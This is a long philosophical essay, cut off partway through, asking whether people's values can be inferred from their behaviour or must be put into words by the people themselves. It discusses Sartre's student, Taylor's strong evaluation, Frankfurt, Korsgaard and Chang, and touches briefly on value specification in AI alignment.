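# Can human values be specified from outside, or must they be articulated by those who hold them?

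## The question and the terms it needs

A doctor may have to choose a treatment for a patient who cannot speak, and an economist may have to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. Both need to know what other people value. The two obvious ways to find out are to study what people do and to ask them. Philosophers and social scientists have argued since the nineteenth century about how far observation can go in understanding people. Part of the argument is about method, and part is about whether a settled value always exists before someone has tried to put it into words.

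Suppose a woman of forty-five leaves a well-paid job at an insurance company to work night shifts in a hospice, for about a third of the salary. An onlooker knows this much, and knows that she turned down a promotion the month before she resigned. At least four accounts of what she values fit the facts:

1. She feels compassion for dying people and wants them to have company at night.
2. She feels guilty. Her father died alone while she was travelling for work, and she is trying to make up for it.
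3. She believes that God requires her to tend the sick.
4. She could no longer stand the insurance company, and the hospice was the first place to offer her something else.

Each of these explains the resignation, the pay cut and the nights. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to represent what people care about, makes the same point with the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships, a choice that looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure.

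The onlooker can keep watching. If the hospice closed, a woman who only wanted to escape might take any tolerable job, while a compassionate one would probably look for another hospice. But so would a woman moved by guilt or religious duty. Guilt might ease after a few years while religious duty might not, so telling them apart could take years. Motives can also mix. Someone can leave a job out of exhaustion and choose the hospice out of compassion, and then the onlooker has to work out how much each motive contributed.

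Asking her might quickly settle what years of watching her would not. She could mention the two easier jobs she turned down because they seemed pointless. She could give a fifth explanation that nobody had considered, such as that people near death stop pretending and she wants to be around that. She could also say which of her motives she endorses. Perhaps guilt gets her to work and she wishes it didn't, which nobody could tell from the staff rota because she turns up either way.

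She could also be wrong about her motive. It is awkward to tell a new colleague that she wanted to escape, and compassion sounds better. She might sincerely believe she acted out of compassion, while her sister, who heard her complain about the insurance company for ten years, knows otherwise. Or she might have no answer ready, make one up because someone asked, and believe it from then on.

A subtler risk is that she values the work deeply but can say little about why. The philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan argues in *Beyond Words* that people commonly form commitments by directly appreciating the thing they value, and that most of the central commitments in a good human life are like this. If so, a halting answer from the woman would be poor evidence that she doesn't care.

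### Value, desire, preference

A value is something a person takes to be worth wanting, upholding or living by, and by which they can judge their own wants. The last part of the definition matters most because it separates values from wants. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn included a similar idea in his 1951 definition, which the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society reproduces. He defined a value as a conception of "the desirable" that influences which means and ends people select. The desirable is different from the desired. The woman wants a cigarette on her break, but she doesn't think wanting it does her credit. Kluckhohn also allowed the conception to be "explicit or implicit", so a person can hold a value without ever stating it.

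Gary Watson based his account of free action on the difference between wanting and valuing. In *Free Agency* (1975), he argued that a person who acts unfreely is unable to get what he most wants, or values. One example is a smoker who values her health but smokes anyway. Charles Taylor has a related idea, strong evaluation, which matters most in the case of Sartre's student. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) traces this idea through Taylor's work.

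A desire is a want, which a person may or may not approve of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that the only essential feature of a desire is a disposition to act. If Nora desires tea, she is disposed to get some, and her pleasant thoughts about tea are side effects. Rival theories stress other features, or add them to the disposition. If the most widely held theory is right, an onlooker could learn about a person's desires by watching what she does, because dispositions to act tend to show up in action. But even then, the onlooker would not learn which of those desires she would defend.

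A preference is a ranking of one option above another, whatever the reason. It is always comparative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains, whereas "good" and "desired" can apply to a single thing. In the entry's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Two people could both rank the wood above the bricks, even if one wants it for a fire and the other for a statue.

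A preference need not reflect a value. Most people who prefer tea to coffee, for example, have no value at stake. People can also hold values without ranking them, as when someone cares a great deal about both the pyramids of Giza and the giant panda but can't say which loss would be worse. People who study values often work with preferences instead, partly because rankings are easier to collect. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers who want AI systems to follow human values commonly leave "values" undefined and use preferences in their place. Economists call a preference that they infer from someone's choices a revealed preference, which is the subject of the case about a shopper.

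### Observing and articulating

Behaviour is anything a person does that an onlooker could record. It includes speech, which complicates the contrast between watching and asking. Someone who counts how often the woman says "duty" is treating her words as data, much like her shift times, while someone who asks what she meant by "duty" and treats her reply as an explanation is getting her own account.

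Given that difference, a specification comes "from outside" when another party states someone's values from behaviour, data or theory, without that person's own account. The sister's verdict is an outside specification if it rests on what she saw. A statistical model's output and a philosopher's list of what every human being needs are also outside specifications.

Articulation means putting into words what matters to a person and why, including what she felt but had not yet said. Taylor thinks this differs in kind from ordinary description. In a passage quoted in Carrigan's *Groping nervously towards the expression of inner life* (2022), he compares it with calling a table brown, which leaves the table unchanged. An articulation tries to give form to something "initially inchoate, or confused, or badly formulated", and Taylor holds that the attempt changes what is being articulated, because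 it shapes a person's sense of what she wants or finds important.

### Three questions in one

Whether someone else could specify the woman's values is really three questions, and people who disagree about it are often answering different ones.

One question is whether an observer could know what a person values, and how surely. The observer might be a sister who has known her for forty years or a statistician with her complete records. The answer depends mostly on evidence and may well differ from one value to another.

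There is also the question of whether stating a value partly creates it. Suppose that before her job interview the woman felt only a vague pull towards the hospice. When the interviewer asks why she applied, she finds herself saying that nobody should die alone. From then on she has a standard she can fail to meet, and slipping home early on a quiet night counts against her in a way it didn't before. She may have discovered what she had valued all along, or saying it may have turned the pull into a value, and it could easily be some of each.

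Another question is who has authority. If she and her sister disagree about her values, whose statement should count when a decision depends on it? People normally give special standing to what a person says about her own mind. Philosophers call this first-person authority, and the case of the reversed questionnaire challenges it. Authority can also be a matter of rights. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks who has the right to choose the principles that go into AI systems. He argues that nobody can determine what ought to be done just by studying what people do or already believe, because people can be mistaken. On that view, more data about the woman would not tell anyone whether to defer to her.

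Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A pollster may be able to predict a citizen's vote almost perfectly, but that doesn't give the pollster the authority to cast it. A man can have every right to write his own will and still understand his own attachments rather badly.

Whether the woman's words help to make her values is also a separate question from who can know those values and who has the last word on them. A promise exists only because someone spoke certain words, yet the person who heard them knows what was promised. Similarly, the woman's words might help to make her values, and the interviewer who heard them might still know what those values are. Helping to make a value doesn't give her the last word on it either. Taylor (1971), in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, rejects the idea that "thinking makes it so". He argues that a person cannot force just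 any new description on herself, and that other people may legitimately judge a description she gladly adopts to be inauthentic or wrong-headed, though they may be mistaken too. Conversely, a society might give her the last word simply because it distrusts everyone else who wants it, even if her values were fixed in childhood and talking never affected them.

Arguments about human values tend to go wrong by confusing one question with another. An engineer shows that a model predicts people's choices well and concludes that nobody needs to ask them. A defender of patients' rights starts from the claim that patients should decide and ends up assuming that they can't be wrong about themselves.

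### Two positions

According to the first position, values are patterns in what people do, or the hidden causes of those patterns, and an observer can infer them. Kluckhohn, in *The Scientific Study of Values and Contemporary Civilization*, describes a naturalistic approach on which values can be studied by the same methods as anything else in empirical science, and reports that it guided the research project on values to which the essay belongs. One can hold this view without denying that people have minds. Guala, in *Preferences*, argues that the preferences economists study are neither regularities in behaviour nor mental states, but dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different underlying causes. Much AI research similarly assumes that a machine can learn what people value by observing them, as Smart and colleagues note critically. The position has much in its favour. People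 constantly infer each other's values from conduct, and usually trust conduct over speech when the two conflict. Infants can't give an account of their values, and the dead can't add to the accounts they left. An inference also makes predictions that can fail, unlike many sincere statements about values. A defender would say that four accounts fit the hospice case because the onlooker has seen so little. The accounts disagree about what the woman would do in other circumstances, so observing her in enough of them should rule out most of the wrong ones.

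On the second position, a person's values are part of how she understands herself, and nobody can identify them while leaving that understanding out. Taylor calls the human being a "self-interpreting animal", meaning that what things mean to a person depends on how she interprets them. His example is shame. One cannot identify a feeling as shame without the idea of a shameful situation, or explain that idea without referring back to shame. Guilt seems to work the same way. To feel guilty about her father, the woman must see herself as having wronged him, so an onlooker who lists "guilt" has already made a claim about how she sees her past. Much the same is true of "religious duty". On this position, she can still be wrong about herself. Taylor says interpretation aims to replace a "confused, incomplete, partly erroneous" self-interpretation with a correct one, and he wants the interpreter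 to look at her conduct as well as her words. But a correct account would still describe how things matter to her, and accepting it would change how she acts. A defender of the first position can reply that her self-understanding is just one more hidden thing to infer. The hardest point between the two sides is probably whether anyone could infer it without first sharing her language and something of her way of life.

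Nine cases test different parts of these positions. Sartre's student has to choose before there is any conduct to read, which raises the question of whether there are any values to find. A raised hand and a bargaining table show how much of an action a bare record can miss. The shopper is included because economists have worked out in most detail how to read choices. The machine watching a person is included because its designers have to write down every assumption that a human observer makes without noticing. A stranger learning a community's moral words tests how far an outsider can get by joining in. The questionnaire with reversed answers raises doubts about how well people know their own values. Deprivation is a harder problem for them, since they may have trimmed their wants to fit poor or unjust conditions, and a list of what every life needs is one attempt to correct for that from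 outside. When patients cannot speak, someone else has to decide, and the choice is between relatives and statistical predictors. In the last case, a language model interviews people to help them say what they value, which reverses the machine's usual role.

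## Sartre's student: are values chosen or found?

The woman at the hospice had already acted, so an onlooker had something to go on. Jean-Paul Sartre described someone who had not acted yet. Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, tells of a pupil who came to him for advice during the war. The young man's father had quarrelled with his mother and leaned towards collaborating with the Germans. His elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he burned to avenge him. He could try to reach England and join the Free French Forces, or he could stay with his mother, who lived alone with him and had no other consolation. (Retellings often send him to the Resistance instead, which makes no difference to the argument.)

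Anything he did for his mother would certainly help her, but only her. Fighting might serve a whole nation, but it might also achieve nothing, since he could be stuck indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way, or reach Algiers and spend the war filling in forms.

Sartre considers where the student might look for an answer. Christian doctrine requires him to love his neighbour and take the harder road, but doesn't specify which neighbour to love or which road is harder. Kant's ethics requires him to treat people as ends and never as means. If he stays with his mother, he treats her as an end but risks using the men who fight for him as means. If he goes, the risk is reversed.

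The student's own idea was to follow his feelings and stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else. Sartre replies that the student can't know how strong his love is until he has acted on it. A man may say he loves a friend enough to give up a certain sum of money for him, but only giving up the money proves it. If the student stays, that makes it true that he loved her enough, so he can't use that love beforehand as his reason to stay. Advice won't settle it either, because anyone who consults a priest has to choose which one, and some priests collaborated while others resisted. Sartre had only one answer for him: "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

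This advice follows from Sartre's view that no God designed human beings for a purpose, as an artisan designs a paper-knife, so nobody can derive values from human nature. He holds that people who act come to realise that an option has value only because they choose it. Charles Taylor calls this radical choice, a choice that rests on no reasons. Sartre denies that it is capricious. He compares it to painting, where nobody can say in advance which picture the artist ought to make, and nobody blames the artist for that.

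If Sartre is right, an observer could not have specified the student's values the night before he decided, however good the evidence, and the student could not have articulated them, because they did not yet exist. After the decision, an observer could specify them fairly well, since Sartre also holds that there is no love apart from the deeds of love and that a man is the sum of his actions.

### Taylor's reply

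Taylor agrees that the student's dilemma is cruel, but thinks Sartre draws the wrong lesson from it. His reply comes from a 1976 essay, *Responsibility for Self*, which Middelkoop (2020), in *A Phenomenological Defence of Radical Re-evaluation*, quotes and explains. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. The student is in a real dilemma. He isn't just undecided, as he might be about lunch.
2. It is a dilemma because his mother and his country both already have a claim on him.
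3. Suppose the claims got their force from his choice. Then he could take it away again by choosing. He could declare his mother's claim dead on Tuesday morning and set off for Spain with a clear conscience.
4. He can't do that. If he goes, he will be leaving his mother in despair, and he will know it.
5. So the claims had their force before he chose, and his choice can't be where it comes from.

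Taylor accepts that the student still has to choose, possibly with nothing further to guide him. In Taylor's view, a person can make a radical choice between two claims but can't create the claims by choosing. Middelkoop adds that someone would only need to make a radical choice if they already felt the worth of both options.

In *The Ethics of Authenticity*, Taylor (1991) argues for the same conclusion with a sillier example. Nobody can make wiggling their toes in warm mud the most significant thing a person can do just by deciding that it is. If someone said it was, listeners would need an explanation before they could understand the claim, perhaps that mud is the element of the world spirit and one makes contact with it through the toes. But an explanation can be wrong, so the person's decision doesn't settle the matter.

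The third step of the argument is open to doubt, because people do create claims they can't cancel. A man who promises the same Saturday to two friends has made his own dilemma, and declaring one promise void won't get him out of it. Taylor could answer that a promise binds because it matters to keep one's word, and that the man didn't choose for that to matter. This seems a good answer, but it means the dilemma alone doesn't prove the point.

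Sartre could also reply that what people usually call their will is probably the result of "a prior and more spontaneous decision". Perhaps the student chose long ago to be a devoted son and a patriot, and those two choices now conflict. But it is hard to say why that counts as choosing. The student may never have seen an alternative, can't remember making the choice, and can't quickly undo it.

Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only choice as the source of the claims. The student may be unable to cancel his mother's claim simply because he can't stop loving her. Its force could then come from his love and fade if the love did. Taylor thinks the claim has a deeper basis than the student's love, and he needs more theory to explain what that is.

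### From wanting to worth

Taylor built that theory on an idea of Harry Frankfurt's, which he introduces at the start of *What Is Human Agency?*, the 1985 version of his essay. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) points out that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. One of his examples is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might prudently make sure he couldn't.

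Unlike the doctor, most people who want to have a desire also want it to move them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Teaching notes from Pomona College explain this with his unwilling addict, whose will is not free because it isn't the will he wants. Frankfurt contrasts the addict with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

The student could have a second-order volition too. Sartre calls the student's wish for revenge somewhat primitive, though generous. If the student agreed, he might still want to go to England but wish he were moved by something better than revenge.

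In 1975, Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt's account on the grounds that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If the student wants revenge and also wants not to want it, he has two conflicting desires, and it isn't obvious why the second should count as his real view just because it is about the first.

Taylor avoids the problem by asking what standard a person uses to judge her desires. In weak evaluation, the standard is what she happens to want or what is convenient. Taylor's example is a choice between an exhilarating holiday in the north and a relaxing one in the south. If a woman picks the south because she feels like lying on a beach, and next year she feels like mountains instead, she won't think she has betrayed anything.

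Now suppose her brother calls while she is packing. He is just out of hospital and has nobody to look after him. She still wants to go to the beach as much as before, but she thinks it would be selfish to go. This is strong evaluation, because she is judging her want by a standard rather than reporting a second want that outweighs it. If she goes anyway and enjoys herself, her enjoyment won't show that the standard was wrong.

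The student evaluates weakly when he asks which route to England would be less trouble, and strongly when he asks whether leaving would be desertion, or whether he is a coward using his mother as an excuse.

In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor gave the definition that most later writers discuss, and Meijer quotes it in full. Strong evaluation involves distinctions of better and worse, or higher and lower, that are "not rendered valid by our own desires, inclinations, or choices" but are independent of them and supply standards for judging them. The dilemma argument covered only choices. By adding desires and inclinations, Taylor commits himself to saying that the student's mother would have a claim on him even if he had stopped caring about her.

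Taylor came to regret the word "evaluation". Evaluating is something people do, so the word suggests that values are products of that activity and depend on people adopting them, which would bring back radical choice. He saw this risk when he introduced the term, and in 1994 he called the word a mistake and said he should find another, though he was still using it in 2016. Laitinen, in *Strong Evaluations and Personal Identity*, notes that "strong" is misleading too, because it doesn't refer to the strength of a desire. People can have very strong desires that they disapprove of. Laitinen also allows that a strong evaluation can be implicit and barely articulate, so it need not be a piece of conscious reflection.

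### Putting the pull into words

Taylor's view that articulating a value changes it may seem hard to reconcile with standards that don't depend on choice. In the 1976 essay, he says that someone who asks whether it is honest to smuggle a radio into the country has a yardstick, because he knows what "honest" means, but that someone who questions the standards he lives by has none. That person has only what Taylor calls "my deepest unstructured sense of what is important", which is still vague and which he is trying to define.

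The student's case shows how words could shape such a sense and how it could also resist them. Suppose he feels drawn to England but has no name for the feeling. He might come to call it avenging his brother or doing his share. The choice matters if he reaches Algiers and the army gives him a desk job. That job would be a defeat if he came for revenge, but it would be enough if he came to do his share, and complaining about it would be vain. Like the woman after her job interview, he now has a standard he can fail to meet, and the standard depends on the description he settled on.

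But the student can still describe his feeling wrongly. Suppose he tells everyone that he wants to do his share, then notices that talk of supply lines bores him and descriptions of an ambush excite him. These reactions count against his description, even though it has changed some of his others. So his earlier feeling rules out some descriptions, but it doesn't dictate a single one. Taylor offers no way to measure how much of the description is discovered and how much is invented.

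Taylor argues that everyone learns the language in which they define themselves through exchanges with people who matter to them, and that they go on arguing with their parents in their heads long after the parents have gone. The student learned what a good son is from someone, quite possibly the mother he is thinking of leaving.

### Caring without choosing

Frankfurt later developed a position between Sartre's and Taylor's. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), he denies that a desire by itself gives anyone a reason to act. He imagines suddenly having a desire to kill his son, whom he loves. He says the desire is real but gives him no reason to shoot, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. He has to decide whether to accept the desire as his own or treat it as foreign to him, and he rejects it in horror. Frankfurt holds that a desire has authority over a person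 only if he identifies with it, and that the ultimate source of practical authority is the will, not reason.

Frankfurt, unlike Sartre, doesn't equate the will with the power to choose. He thinks love belongs to the will, even though people mostly can't decide whom or what to love. He uses the term "volitional necessities" for what his publisher's summary of *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* describes as things people cannot help caring about. Some are nearly universal, such as keeping at least a little contact with other people, and others are personal. Frankfurt's best-known example is Martin Luther, who reportedly said that he could do no other. Luther meant that he couldn't bring himself to act differently and didn't want to be able to, not that something had overpowered him as a craving overpowers an addict.

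In *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt concludes that people who don't know how to live needn't prove that some way of life is the right one. They need to understand what they really care about and then be confident in caring about it. On this view, the student has something to find out, contrary to what Sartre told him, but he would learn a fact about himself rather than what he owes his mother.

In *The Genesis of Values*, published in German in 1997, the German sociologist Hans Joas examines how people come to hold their values. He starts from the apparent paradox that people can't commit to a value just by deciding to, yet don't feel coerced by their deepest commitments. Joas argues that values arise in experiences in which the self takes shape or goes beyond its usual limits. He draws on William James's accounts of religious conversion and Émile Durkheim's work on collective ritual, among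 others. In such experiences something takes hold of a person, and afterwards she feels both bound by it and more fully herself.

The student's brother had died perhaps two or three years before, and that grief could easily be the sort of experience Joas has in mind. It would explain why revenge, or France, matters to him in a way no argument could have brought about. But crowds at fascist rallies also felt that something larger had taken hold of them. Joas keeps the origin of a value separate from its justification, and he has to, because the experience can be much the same whether the cause is good or terrible.

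Both writers support Taylor against Sartre, since they describe values that people hold without having chosen them. But neither shows that these values are worth holding, because a person may be unable to stop caring about something that isn't worth caring about.

### Snobs and holidaymakers

Owen Flanagan doubts that the distinction between weak and strong evaluation is clear enough to be useful. In *Self Expressions* (1996), which Meijer discusses at length, he reads Taylor as sorting people into weak and strong evaluators, and he can't find pure examples of either. Ordinary people scratch where it itches, and even highly principled people plan their holidays the way everybody else does. Flanagan thinks it would be "excessively moralistic" to want them to do otherwise. If Taylor widens "ethical" to cover anyone who judges her desires as better or worse, the term also covers a woman convinced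 of the superiority of her clothes and her social class.

Ruth Abbey and Nicholas Smith together answer the charge of moralism. Abbey replies that Taylor never claimed that every choice involves strong evaluation. The same person can evaluate weakly at one time and strongly at another. Smith replies that Flanagan takes too narrow a view of the standards involved, because moral principles are only one kind. Taylor himself said that the standards could be aesthetic. A pianist who despises a showy performance is evaluating strongly, even though nobody has done anything immoral.

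Meijer argues that Flanagan also mistakes the purpose of the weak evaluator. Taylor imagines someone with no sense of higher and lower to show how unlike a human being that person would be, not to describe a type of person psychologists might find. Meijer accepts that the snob is a strong evaluator. That is probably the right reply, but it means that strong evaluation doesn't guarantee good values, and that the snob's conviction that her standards are independent of her tastes may be part of what is wrong with her.

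The charge of unclarity is harder to answer, and Laitinen, who is sympathetic to Taylor, partly concedes it. He calls weak evaluation "a mixed bag". By Taylor's definition, a weakly evaluated option is good only because someone wants it. But Taylor's own holiday examples don't fit this definition, because rest and exhilaration are worth something whether or not a particular traveller wants them. A fortnight of wiggling one's toes in the mud of a nearby wasteland would fit, since it has nothing to recommend it except that someone wants it. Laitinen concludes that strong evaluations differ in kind from preferences based only on desire, but only in degree from preferences based on small values like rest, so Taylor's examples put the sharp line in the wrong place.

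Paul Johnston makes a deeper criticism, arguing that strong evaluation is avoidable because people can have standards for their desires without believing that those standards are independent of them. For example, a woman whose main goal is to become famous can judge her other desires by whether they help, and find that her wish to stay in bed does not. Yet she can cheerfully admit that fame matters to her only because of how she grew up. Meijer answers that Johnston ignores the experience of some goods as incomparably higher, and that the popularity of views like his only shows how widespread reductive thinking is. This answer is weak, because Johnston could accept that people have this experience and deny that they have to take it at face value.

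Taylor has a better reply, in an interview that Meijer quotes, which is to ask whether we would mind losing a concern. Someone with a taste for ice cream may not mind losing it, but most people would be appalled at the idea of losing their concern about people being tortured. The fame-seeker might well be relieved to wake up one day without her ambition. This test separates two kinds of concern, and anyone can try it. But Frankfurt could explain the result without independent standards, by saying that people care about torture and also care about continuing to care. Taylor has to claim that a person who stopped minding torture would be missing something, not merely that her former self would have disliked the change.

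### Does it only feel independent?

J. L. Mackie argued that this sense of missing something is a mistake, though a natural one. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he agreed with Taylor about the experience. People who make moral judgements mean to describe how things are, independently of what anyone wants. But Mackie thought all such claims are false. Objective values would have to be unlike anything else in the universe, since merely knowing about them would have to move people to act. He also thought moral disagreement between societies was easier to explain by their different ways of life than by some of them perceiving values poorly. He explained the feeling that values are independent of us as projection, much as people who find a fungus disgusting tend to talk as if foulness were a property of the fungus.

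Simon Blackburn accepts much of that picture but denies that anyone has made a mistake. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), he argues that moral judgements express attitudes, and that claims that morality is independent of our attitudes do so too. On his view, kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog, and it would be callous to say that it is wrong because people disapprove and would be fine if they stopped. So a person can sincerely say that kicking dogs would be wrong whatever anyone felt about it, without believing in any strange moral objects.

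All three philosophers can therefore account for what it is like to be the student, and his feeling that his mother's claim doesn't depend on him can't show which of them is right. Taylor more or less admits this. In a 2011 essay that Meijer quotes, he says that strong evaluations can't stand on their own just because people feel them strongly, and that they are open to criticism because they are claims to truth. His positive argument is that people can't make sense of their lives, or decide what to do, without making such evaluations. Mackie could reply that a belief can be both indispensable and false. Meijer concludes that Taylor's views on what kind of reality values have are tentative, and that he raises the question more than he answers it.

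We can leave much of this dispute unresolved here, because even Blackburn thinks the student can't settle what he ought to care about just by saying so. A person who thinks his attitudes could be improved already admits that his present ones may be wrong.

### What is left for the will

Christine Korsgaard has defended the will more carefully than Sartre did. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she asks how a realist like Taylor could answer someone who wonders why he should do what he supposedly must. Telling him that the obligation is real doesn't help, because he asked why it should bind him. Her own answer begins with reflection. A person who notices a desire can step back and ask whether to act on it, and needs some principle to decide. People find that principle in their practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as being someone's mother or friend.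 Obligations come from what that identity forbids.

This explains fairly well why the student can't end a claim on him just by declaring it over. To end it, he would have to stop being a son in the sense that matters to him. Korsgaard also limits what people can make binding on themselves. They can give up particular identities, but she argues that they can't value anything without valuing their own humanity, and therefore everyone else's.

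In a reply in the same book, G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso also has a practical identity, which may require him to do dreadful things. Philosophers still dispute whether Korsgaard's argument about humanity can rule out the Mafioso's identity. The order of explanation is also odd. If someone asked the student why he was staying, he would presumably talk about his mother, and it would be a little chilling if he talked about his identity instead.

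Ruth Chang gives the will a smaller role, which suits Sartre's example better. She holds that the facts give people some reasons, while others come from commitments they make. A commitment can create reasons when the given ones don't settle a choice. This happens when two options are "on a par", her term for options that aren't equal even though neither is better.

A small change to the student's situation shows how that could be so. If staying and going were exactly equal, any slight improvement to one would decide the matter. Suppose someone guarantees him a quick passage through Spain, with no time in a camp. Going is now a little better, but he is almost certainly still torn, so the two options can't have been equal before. Some philosophers would say they can't be compared. Chang thinks they can, and that the student may now commit himself to one of them. If he commits himself to his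 mother, he gains a new reason to stay, and another young man in the same position could commit himself to France without making a mistake.

This is compatible with most of what Taylor says, since the claims of mother and country exist before the student commits to either. It also preserves part of Sartre's view. If Chang is right, part of what the student will value next year doesn't exist yet, so nobody, including him, can specify it in advance. An observer with complete records could at best predict what he would choose.

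### Being wrong about one's own values

If values don't depend on choice, the student can be wrong about them in two ways. He can be wrong about what he cares about, as when he says he wants to do his share but is really after revenge. He can also be wrong about what is worth caring about. He might know that he wants revenge but wrongly think it is worth his mother's despair.

Someone else may understand either point better than the student does. His mother may have noticed that he can't bear to feel useless, and that this began long before his brother died. A man who avenged his own brother may be able to tell him what it was like afterwards. Sartre says that choosing an adviser is already choosing the advice, which is often true because people tend to consult those who will agree with them. But if there is something to be right about, an adviser can also surprise the person who chose him.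 Sartre's answer, that the student was free, does not allow for this.

The result is a problem for anyone who thinks people should have the last word on their values because those values are so deep. Laitinen points out that a weak evaluation can't be mistaken, because wanting something is enough to value it weakly. A person's word is therefore close to final on whether she would like vanilla. But when she judges whether she has treated her brother selfishly, she applies a standard that she doesn't control and that other people can apply too, so she has less authority over the things that matter most to her.

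None of that gives the student's mother or teacher the right to decide for him. There may be good reasons to leave the decision to him, for instance that he is the one who would sit in the Spanish camp. But that reason is about who would bear the consequences, so it would hold even if he understood himself badly. It also isn't quite decisive, because his mother would bear some of them too.

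## A raised hand and a bargaining table: what a record of behaviour leaves out

Sartre's student hadn't acted yet. Once somebody has, an observer can record the act but must decide how to describe it. Suppose a town council is voting on whether an unpopular sect may hire the town hall. Three councillors raise their hands, and the clerk records three votes in favour. One councillor is defending free speech. Another would be content for the sect to meet elsewhere, but his party promised to open the hall to everyone, and he wants to protect its honour. The third believes that civilisation will break down if councils start choosing who may pray. The minutes are accurate, but they don't show that the three councillors had different reasons for their votes.

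The raised hand is an example from Taylor's 1971 essay *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, in which he called people self-interpreting animals. Political scientists at the time mostly wanted a science of observable behaviour. In *Revisiting Charles Taylor's 1971 "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man"*, Yanow (2023) recalls that the essay gave researchers who worked differently a way to defend their work.

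### What the clerk can be sure of

Taylor accepts that the clerk's record is secure. Under the council's rules, raising a hand at the right moment counts as voting for the motion. A councillor might have been stretching, or might not have known what the gesture meant, but the clerk can find out by asking him. Political scientists can record many other acts with similar confidence, such as sending tanks into the streets or locking people in cells.

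Records like these are what Taylor calls brute data, which he defines as data that nobody can challenge by offering another interpretation and that no further reasoning can support or undermine. Philosophers in the empiricist tradition hoped to build knowledge on such data, so that nobody would have to rely on a judgement that others couldn't check. Taylor thought computer models of intelligence were the most rigorous version of this ideal, because a program that runs on input a machine can recognise leaves no room for intuition.

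The councillor's motive is harder to establish than his intention. If he says he meant to vote for the motion, that normally ends the discussion. But if he says he was defending free speech, a colleague could point out that he voted last year to ban a march, and he could reply that the march was a threat to public order. Each could keep producing evidence that the other interprets differently. Political scientists can hardly ignore motives, though, since motives often explain why people voted as they did.

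### Meaning for someone

Taylor calls what the clerk leaves out "experiential meaning". It is always meaning for a subject, who may be one person or a group. It is also the meaning of something, such as a gesture or a situation, though something else could have carried the same meaning. And it exists only in a field of meanings, through its contrast with the others.

His example is the way a subordinate behaves towards a superior, which can be deferential, cringing, mildly mocking or rude. Imagine a junior clerk who bows slightly to his manager. If he is mocking her, he could have done it with an over-prompt "Certainly, madam" instead. If nobody in the office had ever bowed ironically before, his bow makes every later one a little suspect, including those of people who mean it. In a society where nobody gave anyone orders, a bow could be neither deferential nor insolent in this way, because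 there would be no superiors to defer to.

A bare record of behaviour also leaves out shame, which can't be explained without the idea of a shameful situation. A person who feels ashamed wants to hide, but hiding out of shame is different from hiding from an armed pursuer. The description "stayed indoors for three days with the curtains drawn" fits both. To tell them apart, an observer has to know what the person was hiding from, which requires already understanding something about shame.

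### Going round in a circle

This dependence of one interpretation on another is called the hermeneutic circle ("hermeneutic" means concerned with interpretation). If someone doubts that the man behind the curtains is ashamed, a neighbour might mention that he crossed the road to avoid an old friend. But crossing the road is evidence of shame only if he did it to avoid the friend, and avoided the friend because he was ashamed. The neighbour can support that interpretation with another, about the letter the man didn't answer. Readers of a difficult poem are in the same position, since their understanding of each line depends on their understanding of the whole poem, and vice versa.

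A sceptic who never sees the pattern can't be forced to see it. Taylor admits that the interpreter may then wonder whether he is himself trapped in "a circle of illusion". Taylor thinks the sane response is to accept this uncertainty as part of the human situation, which looks like a defect only if we hold an absurdly severe idea of certainty.

He also doesn't require an interpretation to make people look sensible. Someone can act from muddled or contradictory motives, and an accurate account of those motives makes sense of what they did. So a good interpreter might conclude that the councillor who banned the march believes in free speech and also panics easily.

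### Turning values into data

Behavioural scientists had an answer to this. They could give each councillor a questionnaire asking whether he agreed that unpopular groups should be free to meet. His tick in the box would be as definite as his raised hand, so they could treat values as data too, without arguing about what he really believed.

To choose the questions, the researchers must already have had some idea of what councillors care about, and a critic could object that they had misunderstood it. In Taylor's account, behavioural scientists reply by separating discovery from verification. Researchers may get their ideas from insight, gossip or a hunch, but they then verify a correlation, for instance that politically active people are more likely to agree with statements that supposedly express the values of their political system. Whether the correlation holds does not depend on what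 anyone thinks of the hunch behind it.

This is a good reply, and it explains why surveys are useful even when the researchers understand the respondents poorly. But the firmly established correlation is between political activity and ticks. If the researchers report that active citizens value free speech more than other people do, they have interpreted the ticks. One respondent may have agreed because he cares about free speech, and another because he knows that educated people are supposed to. More questions may well separate the two, but the researchers will have to interpret those answers too.

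Taylor mentions that one could doubt in many ways whether such research is free of interpretation, but his main argument is different. Behavioural scientists divide the social world into acts and institutions, which they can record as brute data, and beliefs and values, which belong to individuals and which they can count with surveys. Taylor argues that some meanings fit in neither category.

### The bargaining table

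When a company and a union negotiate, leaving the room may count as breaking off talks, and certain words may count as a new offer. The negotiators can also bargain in good or bad faith. All of this presupposes that the two sides are separate, have their own aims, and deal with each other by choice.

Taylor contrasts this with the traditional Japanese village described by the historian Thomas C. Smith. Village life rested on consensus, and people put a high value on unanimous decisions. They discussed their disagreements, but the consensus would have been destroyed if two distinct parties had formed and each had tried to outvote the other or get the best terms from it. Taylor calls his version of the village simplified.

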